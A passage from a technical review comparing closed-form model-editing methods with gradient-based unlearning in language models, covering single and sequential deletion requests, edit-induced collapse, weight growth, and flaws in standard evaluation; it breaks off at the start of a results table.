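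Yu and colleagues ran the gradient methods on default settings from earlier work, with the same learning rate, five passes through the data and equal weights for forgetting and retention. Some results suggest that these settings were poor. NPO is meant to avoid the collapse that gradient ascent causes, but the model trained with NPO+GD answered multiple-choice questions with about 512 tokens, the maximum allowed, while the original model used about nine. A shorter run or more weight on retention might have helped.

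The comparison also includes no other editing method. Running AlphaEdit with an ordinary refusal as its target would have shown how much the unlearning token adds.

### A single question, and what an edit costs

When a request covers one question, the clearest advantage of an edit is speed. UniErase takes about 12 seconds, compared with about three minutes for the gradient methods. Yu and colleagues made the model forget each of 20 questions about invented authors separately. The average retention score was 73.63 for UniErase and between 69.67 and 73.28 for the other methods, so forgetting a single question did similar damage with every method.

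These retention scores are hard to compare with the batch results. UniErase scored 82.32 on the other invented authors after forgetting 400 questions, so a lower score after forgetting only one is strange. The two tests probably used different retained questions or a different calculation.

The methods differed more in what the model wrote. In Yu and colleagues' example about the author born in Kuwait City, the gradient-ascent and NPO models named another person, and the ME+GD model produced only the letters "f o o". The DPO, IDK+AP and UniErase models all gave an acceptable refusal. A developer with few requests could therefore get a similar result from IDK+AP by waiting three minutes.

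The 12 seconds may not include training the unlearning token, since UniErase took 323 seconds for one round of requests in Bae and colleagues' tests. A developer could train the token once and reuse it for many requests if it works for all of them.

### Why studies disagree about AlphaEdit and WISE

AlphaEdit is the best editor in one of these tests and among the worst in others, and it fails by removing either too much or too little. On the PISTOL contracts, it removed the targeted answers and most of the ones it was supposed to keep. On the famous people in RWKU, Han and colleagues found that it kept the neighbouring knowledge but left most of the targeted knowledge in place.

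Li and colleagues suggest that editing suits knowledge from the original training because its developers designed it to change such knowledge. They think gradient methods do better on knowledge added by fine-tuning. The results for UniErase do not fit this explanation. UniErase uses AlphaEdit's formula, yet it protected neighbours much better on the authors added by fine-tuning than on real people.

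Access to retained data may matter more. Yu and colleagues included the neighbouring questions among the retained keys, so the projection could protect them. Li and colleagues gave AlphaEdit only keys from general text, which contains no made-up contracts. Testing AlphaEdit on PISTOL with the other contracts among the retained keys would help settle this. The gradient methods already had access to those contracts, and their advantage might shrink without it.

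The breadth of the request explains part of the difference on RWKU. Li and colleagues tested the questions they had edited and close rewordings of them. RWKU covers all of a model's knowledge about a person, including questions that the edit prompts did not cover. Local editing depends on the targeted knowledge being cleanly separable from the rest, which Shankar and colleagues note is only approximately true in large models. A single fact is easier to separate than everything about a person.

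The results also seem to depend on the model. AlphaEdit removed most of the targeted facts from Llama-2 but left about half of the overlap in Llama-3.1. Han and colleagues got their weak result on Llama-3, which is closely related to Llama-3.1, so some of the disagreement may come from the model rather than the type of request.

WISE's ranking depends on whether the software uses WISE's side memory. Li and colleagues found that the side memory changed the model's replies, but Hossain and Kagal's software skipped it. Hossain and Kagal also measured forgetting by TOFU's forget quality, which is a much harder test to pass than avoiding the words of the correct answer.

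The probability scores that Li and colleagues report cannot replace such a test. On Llama-2's real-world facts, GRACE and AlphaEdit both scored 0.35 on the forget set, though GRACE left most answers in place and AlphaEdit removed nearly all of them. MEMIT scored 0.82 after it had ruined the model. The appendix describes the score as the probability the model assigns to its own generated answer. If so, a broken model that assigns high probability to one repeated word gets a high score whether or not it retains the facts.

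Multiple-choice tests can reverse a ranking too. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared such tests with questions that models answer in their own words. Methods such as NPO could look harmless on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge even when they had badly damaged the model's writing. Multiple-choice scores also understated the effect of refusal training, because they don't fully reflect a model's refusals in conversation. The same should apply to edits towards a refusal, since a model can refuse to name an author and still pick the right name from a list of four.

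### Newer gradient methods and newer edits

Of the twelve recent gradient methods that Fan and colleagues review, eight appear in neither main comparison. These include SimNPO, which simplifies NPO by removing the comparison with the original model, and RMU, which pushes the model's hidden states for forget-set text towards a random vector. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) searched for good settings for each method separately, using Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU and removing ten famous people at once on RWKU. Neither Li and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues tuned each method in this way.

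Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026), in *GROM*, tested a closed-form edit against several of these newer methods, including SimNPO and RMU. Their edit looks for the change $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\frac{w_r}{r}\lVert\Delta K_r\rVert^2 + \frac{w_f}{s}\lVert\Delta K_f - D\rVert^2 + \mu\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

where $r$ and $s$ are the numbers of retained and forget keys, $w_r$ and $w_f$ weight the two goals, and $\mu$ limits the size of the change. The solution is

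$$\Delta = \frac{w_f}{s}\,DK_f^T\left(\frac{w_r}{r}K_rK_r^T + \frac{w_f}{s}K_fK_f^T + \mu I\right)^{-1}$$

This formula closely resembles MEMIT's, with $D$ in place of the residual. GROM sets $D$ directly, without MEMIT's slow search for each new value. For each token of an old answer, the matching column of $D$ points away from the direction that makes that token likely, so the edit targets the old answer itself and not only a substitute.

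Common words need protection from this, since old answers also contain words such as "the". GROM multiplies each column by

$$\alpha = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{token's share of the retain set}}{\text{token's share of the forget set}}\right)$$

A token that is equally common in both sets gets a weight of 0, and one that is four times as common in the forget set gets 0.75. An invented author's surname that never appears in the retain set gets a weight of 1.

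Batorski and colleagues report that GROM achieved the best trade-off between forgetting and retention on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, and ran up to about 180 times faster than SimNPO. GROM samples a fixed number of keys however long the forget set is, so its running time depends on the size of the model and the number of edited layers, while gradient training takes longer as the forget set grows. GROM's speed advantage was therefore smallest on the smaller TOFU task and largest on the books in MUSE.

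GROM takes keys from every token of the answers or of ordinary text, so it can handle news articles and books that no one has divided into subjects, relations and objects. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit need such triples, so Batorski and colleagues left them out of the MUSE and WMDP tests. On TOFU, they gave the other editors the same retained keys as GROM, which removes one source of unfairness in earlier comparisons. But GROM has no substitute answer for these tasks, so it doesn't control what the model writes in place of the old answer.

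Because the weight change in GROM has an explicit formula, a developer can also calculate exactly how much one example contributed to it without solving the whole problem again. The developer could use the result to account for an individual deletion request. With gradient training, the developer has to estimate the contribution or repeat the training without that example.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, remove the old answer in another way. They multiply the down-projection matrix by a new matrix instead of adding a change to it:

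$$W' = PSW, \qquad M_f^TP = 0$$

The columns of $M_f$ are the values that the original matrix returned for the forgotten facts. $P$ is a projection that removes those directions, and $S$ is solved from a least-squares formula that steers the model towards ending its reply. The edited matrix then cannot return any part of the old values.

This restriction applies to every input, including retained ones. In a model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers, forgetting 400 facts with independent values would remove 400 directions, or about 10%, from the matrix's possible outputs. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend the closed-form version for a few requests and use gradient training for larger sets. Their gradient baseline is plain gradient ascent, so the study adds little to the comparison with stronger gradient methods.

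Neither Li and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues tested models with more than eight billion weights. They also did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Edits could work less well on reasoning models. UniErase relies on the first token of the reply, and a reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens before its answer, any of which could bring back the forgotten name.

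## Why repeated edits damage a model

A service that handles deletion requests for years has to edit the same model many times. Most of what researchers know about the effects comes from experiments with edits that correct facts. In these experiments, a model can tolerate one closed-form edit but lose most of its abilities after a few hundred or a few thousand.

### Gradual forgetting, then sudden collapse

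In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) made CounterFact edits one at a time in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using four random samples of 1,000 statements and never editing the same subject twice. With ROME, nearly every new edit succeeded at first, but the model slowly lost earlier edits, neighbouring facts and performance on four tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Then a single edit caused the model to lose almost all its earlier edits, fail every task and become impossible to edit further. This happened after about 100 edits in some samples and about 1,000 in others.

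MEMIT lasted longer than ROME. When it edited GPT-J one edit at a time, the sudden phase began after about 1,400 edits. Until then, the model had forgotten roughly a third as many earlier edits as with ROME. GPT-2 XL lost its ability to recognise paraphrases well before it collapsed.

The researchers called the edits that triggered ROME's collapse disabling edits. A disabling edit did the same damage to a previously unedited model, so ROME's sudden collapse did not depend on repetition. On average, such an edit moved the layer about 400 times as far from its original weights as a normal edit did. MEMIT's collapse did depend on repetition, because the edit that triggered it in a heavily edited model was harmless in an unedited one.

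### Single edits that ruin a model

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, searched systematically for single edits that disable a model. They restored the original model before each CounterFact edit and counted a collapse when the edited model's perplexity on ordinary text exceeded 1,000. Single ROME edits caused 77 collapses in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama-2-7B, each from a different statement. In GPT-J's worst case, perplexity rose from 50 to 184,391.

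In the two GPT models, the subject of these statements was usually a single common word at the start of the prompt, such as "Minecraft" or "Canada". In Llama-2, it was usually a name ending in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr."

The usual locality score can fail to show such a collapse. One edit left GPT-2 XL with a perplexity of 6,275 and a perfect locality score, while another left perplexity unchanged but had a locality score of zero. The locality test uses only a few short questions, so a collapsed model can pass by chance.

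The cause was the mix of averaged and unaveraged keys in ROME's original code. Gupta and colleagues, in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the software computed

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_o)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{k_*^TC^{-1}k_o}$$

where $k_o$ is the key from the prompt alone. With one key throughout, the denominator is $k_*^TC^{-1}k_*$, which is always positive. With two different keys it can come close to zero, and the update then becomes enormous. This may explain the single words at the start of a prompt. In the plain prompt nothing precedes the subject, whereas the averaged key comes from prompts with a random passage in front, so the two keys could differ greatly. It does not obviously explain the names ending in a full stop.

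After the error in ROME was repaired, 98% of the edited prompts passed at the end of 5,000 sequential CounterFact edits to GPT-J, compared with 62% for the original code. Repeated edits still gradually damaged the model. The repaired version passed 81% of tests on neighbouring facts when each edit started from a fresh model, but only 60% after all 5,000 sequential edits. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the updates still grow and performance on other tasks still declines.

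### Later edits overwrite earlier ones

All edits to a layer add to the same matrix. Suppose edit $j$ set the value for key $k_j$ to $v_j$. After $T$ correctly computed ROME edits, the matrix returns

$$v_j + \sum_{i=j+1}^{T} R_i\,\frac{k_i^TC^{-1}k_j}{k_i^TC^{-1}k_i}$$

for that key, where $R_i$ is the residual of edit $i$. Each later edit shifts the earlier value by an amount that depends on how much the two keys overlap. One small overlap does little harm, but thousands can add up to a large error.

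Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) observed this in Llama-2-7B in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*. They made 200 ROME edits and recorded the values the matrix returned for the first 100, once when each edit was new and again after all 200. The two sets of values were clearly different. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) saw the same effect in the model's answers. They used MEMIT to edit Llama-3-8B in five batches of 20 questions and retested every earlier batch after each new one. Success on the first batch started high and fell sharply, and the later batches worked less well even when they were new.

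AlphaEdit's term for earlier edits addresses this cause directly. Its developers tested it on up to 3,000 edits. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul et al., 2025) extended the test to 10,000 CounterFact edits on Llama-3-8B. After those edits, the model still passed on 73% of the edited prompts and 53% of the prompts about neighbouring facts. Guessing would score about 50% on these tests.

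Making all the edits together can also avoid overwriting, because the least-squares formula then accounts for every key. In the 2025 study by Yang and colleagues, MEMIT worked best when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, and got sharply worse as the batches shrank. A developer with a growing list of deletion requests could therefore apply the whole list to the original model each time. That would require keeping the requests, or at least their keys and values, which is awkward when people have asked for the data to be deleted.

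### Statistics that go out of date

Closed-form editors usually estimate the retained keys once, on the original model, and reuse that estimate for every edit. The estimate gradually becomes inaccurate in MEMIT and AlphaEdit because they change several layers. An edit to layer 4 alters the inputs to layers 5 to 8, so the keys there drift away from the sample used to estimate them. This drift can also weaken the protection for earlier edits if the editor stored their keys when it made them.

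This cannot explain the damage from ROME. ROME changes one matrix and leaves everything before it unchanged, so a given prompt always produces the same key there. Ma and colleagues rely on this when they compare old and new values.

Out-of-date information may do more harm in MEND, an editor that trains a second network to turn gradients into weight changes. That network learns from the original model and then stays fixed while the model changes. In tests by Ma and colleagues, MEND's edits deteriorated markedly after about 15 edits, and so did the model's general abilities after about 20.

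Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, update the statistics as they edit. For each new fact, UltraEdit records the hidden state $h$ at the answer's position and the gradient $g$ there, which indicates how the layer's output should change. It joins them into one vector $z$ and computes

$$\hat z = \frac{z-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the running mean and standard deviation over all edits so far, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. After a batch of $n$ edits with mean $\bar z$, following $N$ earlier ones, the mean becomes

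$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \frac{n}{N+n}(\bar z-\mu)$$

UltraEdit then splits $\hat z$ back into a normalised hidden state $\tilde h$ and gradient $\tilde g$, and sets the desired change to $-\eta\lVert\tilde h\rVert^2\tilde g$, where $\eta$ acts as a learning rate. A least-squares formula that penalises large updates turns these changes into one weight update. Normalising keeps the scale of the updates steady as the model drifts.

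UltraEdit needs no subject, no sample of Wikipedia keys and no slow search for a value. Gu and colleagues built a collection of more than two million question–answer pairs from Wikidata and found that accuracy stayed high as UltraEdit made two million edits. No other editor discussed here has been tested on that scale. UltraEdit ran more than seven times as fast as the previous best method and could edit a 7-billion-weight model on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

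### Weights that keep growing

How fast a matrix grows under repeated edits depends on whether the updates point the same way. For $T$ updates of equal size $d$,

$$\Big\lVert\sum_i\Delta_i\Big\rVert^2 = Td^2 + \sum_{i\neq j}\langle\Delta_i,\Delta_j\rangle$$

where $\langle\Delta_i,\Delta_j\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. If the updates are unrelated, the last sum is zero and the total has size $d\sqrt T$. If they are identical, the total is $dT$. For 10,000 updates, this is the difference between 100 and 10,000 times the size of one. A slight tendency to agree is enough to matter. With an average cosine of only 0.01 between updates, the total is about 1,005 times the size of one, ten times more than for unrelated updates.

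In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the norm of one matrix in layer 3 of GPT-J grew as MEMIT made 10,000 CounterFact edits. The norm is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared weights.

| Edits | Norm with MEMIT | Norm with MEMIT and REVIVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105.51 | 105.51 |
| 2,000 | 5,590.36 | 153.57 |
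| 4,000 | 8,649.95 | 156.45 |
| 6,000 | 13,012.32 | 159.32 |
| 8,000 | 13,871.72 | 161.41 |
| 10,000 | 20,946.66 | 163.47 |

Without REVIVE, the researchers' own remedy, the norm of the combined updates grew by a factor of 3.7 between 2,000 and 10,000 edits. Updates of equal size would have increased it by a factor of about 2.2 if their directions were unrelated, and by a factor of 5 if they all had the same direction. The updates may therefore have pointed partly in the same direction, though they could also have become larger as the model broke down.

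The growth was also very uneven. The norm rose almost 200-fold while the sum of the absolute weights rose less than sixfold, from 688,000 to 3.92 million, which is possible only if a tiny share of the weights became very large. If those large weights were all the same size, they would make up about one in every 2,000 weights.

Large weights in one layer can reduce the influence of the rest of the model. The model rescales the sum of the layers' outputs before choosing a token, so if the edited layers add much longer vectors, everything else contributes a smaller share. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues measured these shares in Llama-3-8B by adding up the lengths of the vectors from every attention and MLP block. Layer 8's MLP block supplied 1% of the total before editing. After 10,000 edits, it supplied 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT. The five layers that MEMIT edited together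 supplied 85%.

Edits succeed partly by increasing the edited layers' contribution to the model's output, an effect called importance hacking. This is another reason to doubt that an edit used for unlearning removes the old answer from the other layers.

### Limiting the size of each update

*Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* reports that a single ROME edit changed 20% of the weights in GPT-2 XL's edited matrix by more than 7.7% of their original size. After 15 edits, 73% of the weights had changed by more than that. The paper's regularisation method, RECT, keeps the 40% of each update with the largest relative changes and sets the rest to zero. This preserved more than 94% of the edits' success and much of the model's performance on other tasks, but the paper leaves open whether RECT would work for many more edits. Zhang and colleagues later found that Llama-3-8B's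 scores on GLUE fell almost to zero after 3,000 edits with RECT, as they did with plain MEMIT.

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues made two changes to MEMIT to create ENCORE. The first penalizes the size of the weight change, which adds a multiple of the identity matrix to the matrix inverted in MEMIT's formula, as in GROM. AlphaEdit already has a similar penalty, which may be why adding another helped it much less than it helped MEMIT.

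ENCORE's second change is to stop the search for a new value as soon as the new answer is the most likely token after every random passage. Existing editors keep searching past that point, which gives the new answer an unnaturally high probability. Llama-3-8B gave facts from its own training an average probability of 0.49 and edited facts 0.75 to 0.99, depending on the editor.

The table shows the results of 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, in batches of 100.

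| Method | Edited prompts | Rephrased prompts | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7% | 49.3% | 51.3% |
| With early stopping | 65.8% | 57.6% | 50.3% |
| With size penalty | 85.7% | 77.1% | 58.5% |
| With both (ENCORE) | 88.8% | 78.2% | 60.1% |

The size penalty produced most of the improvement on these measures, but with the penalty alone the model's writing remained as repetitive as with MEMIT. Adding early stopping largely corrected the repetition. With both methods, the model also kept its scores on six other language tasks.

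Early stopping suits corrections better than deletions. When it was used with MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, the new answers had an average probability of 0.41. If the first token of a refusal had that probability, 59% of sampled replies would begin with something else. An unlearning edit would probably need a longer search, which would cause some of the weight growth that early stopping avoids.

### Disturbing the strongest directions

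Two updates of the same size can do very different amounts of harm, depending on which part of the matrix they change. The singular value decomposition separates these parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_iv_i^T$$

Each term multiplies the part of an input along $v_i$ by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and outputs the result along $u_i$. The dominant terms are those with the largest singular values.

Ma and colleagues prove that the upper limit on how much an edit can disturb stored associations rises with the condition number, which is a matrix's largest singular value divided by its smallest. Repeated edits raised the largest singular value and hardly changed the smallest. In Llama-2-7B, the largest singular value of the combined MEMIT updates was 7 after 10 edits, 23 after 100 and 935 after 200. Because the theorem sets only an upper limit, a high condition number means that serious damage is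 possible but doesn't prove that any has occurred.

Their remedy, PRUNE, shrinks every singular value $\hat\sigma$ of the combined update that exceeds the original matrix's largest one, $\sigma_{\max}$:

$$\hat\sigma \;\rightarrow\; \sigma_{\max} + \log_\alpha\hat\sigma - \log_\alpha\sigma_{\max}$$

For example, with a $\sigma_{\max}$ of 10 and logarithms to base 2, 935 would become about 16.5. After 100 edits to Llama-2-7B, performance on other tasks fell almost to zero with plain MEMIT but stayed close to the original level with PRUNE. Those tests stopped at a few hundred edits. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, PRUNE did no better than plain MEMIT after 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B.

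PRUNE limits the size of an update but not its direction. Zhang and colleagues argue that direction matters more, and they tested this on Llama-3-8B. When they rebuilt its MLP matrices using only the dominant terms that make up 5% of the sum of the singular values, the model kept about 63% of its performance on GLUE. They also added random disturbances of equal size to different groups of directions. Disturbing the strongest directions sharply reduced performance, while disturbing the weakest had little effect.

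The third experiment followed the dominant directions through 2,000 MEMIT edits, in 20 rounds of 100. Performance held up for about ten rounds and had collapsed by the twentieth, when individual dominant directions were nearly perpendicular to their original orientations. The dominant part as a whole became sharply less similar to the original only after about round 15, when performance was already falling. The first two experiments show that damaging these directions is enough to harm a model. The third shows that such damage accompanies collapse, but the timing means that something else may have started the decline.

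REVIVE removes the part of each update that touches the dominant directions. If the columns of $U_k$ and $V_k$ are the $k$ strongest output and input directions of the original matrix, the editor applies

$$\Delta_{\text{safe}} = (I-U_kU_k^T)\,\Delta\,(I-V_kV_k^T)$$

AlphaEdit's projection protects input directions that are common in a sample of text. REVIVE derives its protected directions from the model's weights and protects output directions as well as input directions. It can be added to any editor that changes weights. The table shows some results after 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B.

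| Method | Rephrased prompts, CounterFact | Neighbouring facts, CounterFact | Edited questions, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 9.4% | 89.7% | 35.7% |
| MEMIT | 55.0% | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| RECT | 54.9% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| PRUNE | 55.7% | 48.6% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 56.9% | 52.3% | 90.6% |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 84.6% | 62.2% | 83.5% |
| AlphaEdit with REVIVE | 90.1% | 60.2% | 93.4% |

Without REVIVE, AlphaEdit did well on zsRE, but on CounterFact the edited model's GLUE scores collapsed after 8,000 edits. The number of edits a method can handle therefore depends on the data as well as the method. Methods with REVIVE kept an average of 86% of the model's GLUE performance after 10,000 edits. After 20,000 CounterFact edits, adding REVIVE raised success on edited prompts by an average of 75% relative to the same editors without it.

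Even with REVIVE, the score on neighbouring facts fell from about 90% to about 60%, on a test where guessing would score around 50%. General abilities can therefore survive a long series of edits while much of the knowledge close to the edited facts is lost. In unlearning, the retain set often consists of that knowledge.

### Standard tests overstate success

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues argue that editing looks more successful in research than it would in use. They built the QAEdit test from three ordinary question-answering data sets and applied each edit to a fresh model. The average success rate was about 96% on the standard editing tests, but 38.5% when Llama-2-7B-Chat answered the same sort of questions in the normal way. ROME's success rate fell from 95.5% to 58.5%, and WISE's from 99.8% to 21.6%.

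They traced the difference to four habits in the standard tests:

- The test uses the same bare prompt as the edit, with no instructions before the question.
- The software supplies the correct earlier words at every step, as in GRACE's perplexity test. This technique is called teacher forcing.
- The software cuts off the reply at the length of the correct answer, which hides any repetition or false statement that follows.
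- The score gives credit for matching some of the words in a wrong answer.

Teacher forcing and the cut-off inflated the results most. When the researchers let Llama-3-8B finish its replies to bare questions, ROME's success fell from 95% to 48%. Many models gave the right answer and then repeated or contradicted it.

Repeated edits lowered the scores much further. After 1,000 edits applied one at a time, the six methods averaged 9.3% across three models. ROME and MEMIT, which had averaged above 50% after a single edit, scored at most 0.2%. This version of ROME included the repair from *Rebuilding ROME*, so the repair did not make it usable for long sequences of edits on these models. Repaired ROME had scored 98% on GPT-J, but that was a different model, and the CounterFact test used there is much easier because it only compares two probabilities.

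The study did not test AlphaEdit, ENCORE, REVIVE or UltraEdit, so its figures cannot show how well these newer remedies work. But much of the evidence for the first three comes from the same easy CounterFact test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use the newer evaluation methods.

A model that produces only gibberish can get a perfect score for forgetting on an unlearning test. A test of repeated edits should therefore examine the model's complete replies to questions it should still be able to answer, and count a refusal as successful only if the model stops after giving it.

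### When every edit writes the same refusal

The experiments above mostly gave each edited fact its own new answer, whereas unlearning can use one refusal for every request. The formulas suggest that using a shared refusal makes some kinds of accumulation milder and others worse, but none of these studies measured the effect, so this is an inference.

An update for one fact has the form $\Delta_i = R_iu_i^T$, where $R_i$ is the residual and $u_i$ depends on the key. The overlap between two updates is

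$$\langle\Delta_i,\Delta_j\rangle = (R_i\cdot R_j)(u_i\cdot u_j)$$

Using the same refusal for every edit tends to align the residuals, but the total norm grows faster than $\sqrt T$ only if the key directions also align. The table shows the total norm after 400 updates, each of size 1, where "unrelated" means perpendicular.

| Answers | Keys | Total norm | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
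| Unrelated | Unrelated | 20 | 1 |
| Same refusal | Unrelated | 20 | 20 |
| Same refusal | Same key, each update ignoring the others | 400 | 400 |
| Same refusal | Same key, residual recomputed each time | 1 | 1 |

The third row matches an example from Ma and colleagues, in which an editor makes the same edit $N$ times and the largest singular value grows $N$-fold. But by their own definition, a sequential editor computes each update from the model that the previous edit left, so a second ROME edit with the same key and refusal changes almost nothing. MEMIT closes only part of the gap each time. At the earlier estimate of 52% per edit, one, two and three identical edits would close a total of 52%, 77% and 89% of the original gap, and further repeats would never close more than all of it. Further requests about one person should therefore do little extra damage.

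Requests about unrelated people look more dangerous (second row). The weights grow no faster than they do with varied answers, but all the growth is in one output direction. PRUNE was designed to limit this kind of change, in which one direction has a large singular value.

The model could then start to answer retained questions with the refusal. Suppose the key of a retained question overlaps slightly with each of 400 edits, so that each edit shifts its value by 1% of a full edit. If the edits have unrelated answers, the shifts mostly cancel and add up to 20% of a full edit. If they all push towards the same refusal, the shifts add up to four full edits, and the model would probably refuse the retained question. The larger total assumes that the overlaps all have the same sign, which is most plausible when the questions closely resemble one another.

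The damage that Hossain and Kagal's 400 "dummy" edits did to knowledge of other invented authors fits this picture.

A shared refusal might also interfere with UltraEdit, which subtracts the average gradient before computing an update. If every request has the same refusal as its target, the gradients may share a large component, and subtracting their average could remove much of the push towards refusing. UltraEdit's two million edits each inserted a particular fact, so its success there may not carry over to a long list of deletions.

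## Requests that arrive one after another: edits against gradient unlearning

Studies of unlearning use much shorter streams of requests than general editing research does. Yu and colleagues ran UniErase and eight gradient methods for up to ten rounds, and Han and colleagues used Consistency-Aware Editing (CAE) to remove knowledge about five people, one after another. Three other studies test gradient methods on four to ten successive requests but include no closed-form edits.

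### UniErase over ten and nine rounds

Yu and colleagues use two streams of requests, both with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and TOFU's questions about invented authors. In the first, the model has to forget 400 questions in ten rounds of 40, with the other 3,600 as the retain set. In the second, it has to forget 3,600 questions in nine rounds of 400, which leaves only 400 to retain.

Over the ten rounds of 40, four gradient methods scored higher than UniErase on forgetting but severely damaged the model's general ability, which fell to about 25 out of 100 with DPO+GD and DPO+KL, and to about 0 with GA+GD and GA+KL. The other gradient methods did less damage but forgot less. Their balance score, the average of forgetting and retention, stayed at about 55, while UniErase's stayed at about 75. UniErase's average retention score was 1.5 to 1.8 times theirs, and its forgetting score was about 14% higher.

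UniErase had almost the same balance score, 75.4, when it handled 400 questions in one batch, so splitting the work into ten rounds did little visible harm. The gradient ascent method GA+GD had a retention average of 57 after one batch of 400, but the model was almost useless after ten rounds of 40. GA+GD made five passes through each forget set in both tests, so extra passes cannot explain the difference.

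In the longer stream, the model had to forget 180 of the 200 authors. UniErase kept the highest MMLU score of all the methods, and it varied little from round to round. One likely reason is that its retained keys include a large sample of general knowledge, which stays the same size however many authors the model has to forget. The gradient methods had only the 400 remaining questions about invented authors to train on.

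Yu and colleagues report a forgetting score for each round but do not say whether they retested earlier rounds, so it is unclear whether later edits bring back answers the model had stopped giving. This could happen, because the formula in their paper has no term to protect earlier edits.

UniErase did much worse in Bae and colleagues' ten-round test of unlearning facts about real people. In that test, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B kept much of what it was meant to forget and lost other facts about the same people.

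### Five people in turn

Han and colleagues removed knowledge of Stephen King, Bruce Lee, Jackie Chan, Warren Buffett and Christina Aguilera from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in that order. After each removal, they retested the model on all five. The table gives the forget scores, where a lower score means less knowledge of the person remains in the model.

| Last person removed | King | Lee | Chan | Buffett | Aguilera |
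|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| King | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Lee | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Chan | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Buffett | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Aguilera | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Every removal held to the end, which is good evidence that later edits did not undo earlier ones. But the model also lost knowledge of people who had not yet been removed. Removing Lee lowered Chan's score from 0.79 to 0.57, which is understandable because both are martial-arts film stars. Removing Chan then lowered Buffett's score from 0.76 to 0.26, although Buffett is an investor with no obvious link to either.

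Han and colleagues do not discuss this drop. Every edit has the same target answer, "Unknown", so small shifts in the same direction could add up for people whom no request covers. But Aguilera's score barely changed, so the model had not simply begun to refuse questions about everyone. Han and colleagues report no scores for neighbouring knowledge or general ability during the sequence, so it is unclear how many other people the edits affected. They call sequential unlearning an open challenge.

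### Why a sequence harms gradient methods more

Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, give two reasons why gradient methods deteriorate over a sequence of requests. First, each request does some damage, which adds up. Second, in what they call cascading degradation, early requests partly erase the material that later ones target. Training against this partly erased knowledge then does more harm than the same training would have done to the original model.

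Researchers made a model forget five groups of invented authors one after another, using NPO with a retaining term. The probability of each group's answers had already fallen well below its original level before that group's turn. The researchers then made the original model forget each group separately, adjusting the training so that it forgot roughly as much as it had in the sequence. Each request reduced the model's general ability more in the sequence than it did separately, and the difference grew with later requests.

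Wuerkaixi and colleagues also prove a version of this result for gradient ascent in a simple logistic classifier. They show that unlearning one data set increases the weight change needed to unlearn a related one, by an amount that grows with the number of training steps. The gradient for each example is proportional to $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability of the right answer. If an earlier request has lowered $\pi$ from 0.9 to 0.3, $1-\pi$ rises from 0.1 to 0.7, so the weights move seven times as far at the first step.

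### ALKN

Their method, ALKN, builds on task vectors. For request $t$, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the current model on the material to be forgotten, so that the copy knows it better. The developer then moves the current weights in the opposite direction:

$$\theta^{t} = \theta^{t-1} - \lambda\left(\theta_{\text{ft}}^{t} - \theta^{t-1}\right)$$

Here $\theta_{\text{ft}}^{t}$ stands for the weights of the fine-tuned copy, and $\lambda$ is 0.8. The fine-tuning loss has a lower bound, so the training can settle, whereas gradient ascent can continue indefinitely. ALKN makes three changes to the fine-tuning:

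- It multiplies each token's loss by $\sigma(10(\pi-1))$, where $\pi$ is the probability the model gave that token before the round. A token that the model predicted with certainty has a weight of 0.5, and one it predicted with a probability of 0.5 has a weight of only 0.007. Partly forgotten material therefore has little effect.
- It lets all the weights change at the start of each round but only 30% of them by the end. The selection should favour weights that earlier requests left alone and that can change without harming retained knowledge.
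- It uses a lower learning rate for weights that earlier requests changed substantially.

The printed rule for selecting weights appears to have a sign error. It favours weights for which the forget-set and retain-set losses have gradients of the same sign. Fine-tuning moves each weight against its forget-set gradient, and the subtraction then moves it along that gradient. When the two gradients share a sign, this raises both losses, so the rule favours changes that harm retained knowledge. The selection still helped in the experiments, so either the code differs from the printed rule or the benefit comes mainly from changing fewer weights.

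The main test used Phi-1.5, a small language model, and five requests that each covered four of TOFU's authors. The table shows word overlap with the answers to be forgotten in the current request, and model utility. An overlap of about 0.35 counts as sufficient forgetting. Utility was 0.524 at the start.

| Method | Overlap, first request | Utility after first | Overlap, fifth request | Utility after fifth |
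|---|---|---|---|---|
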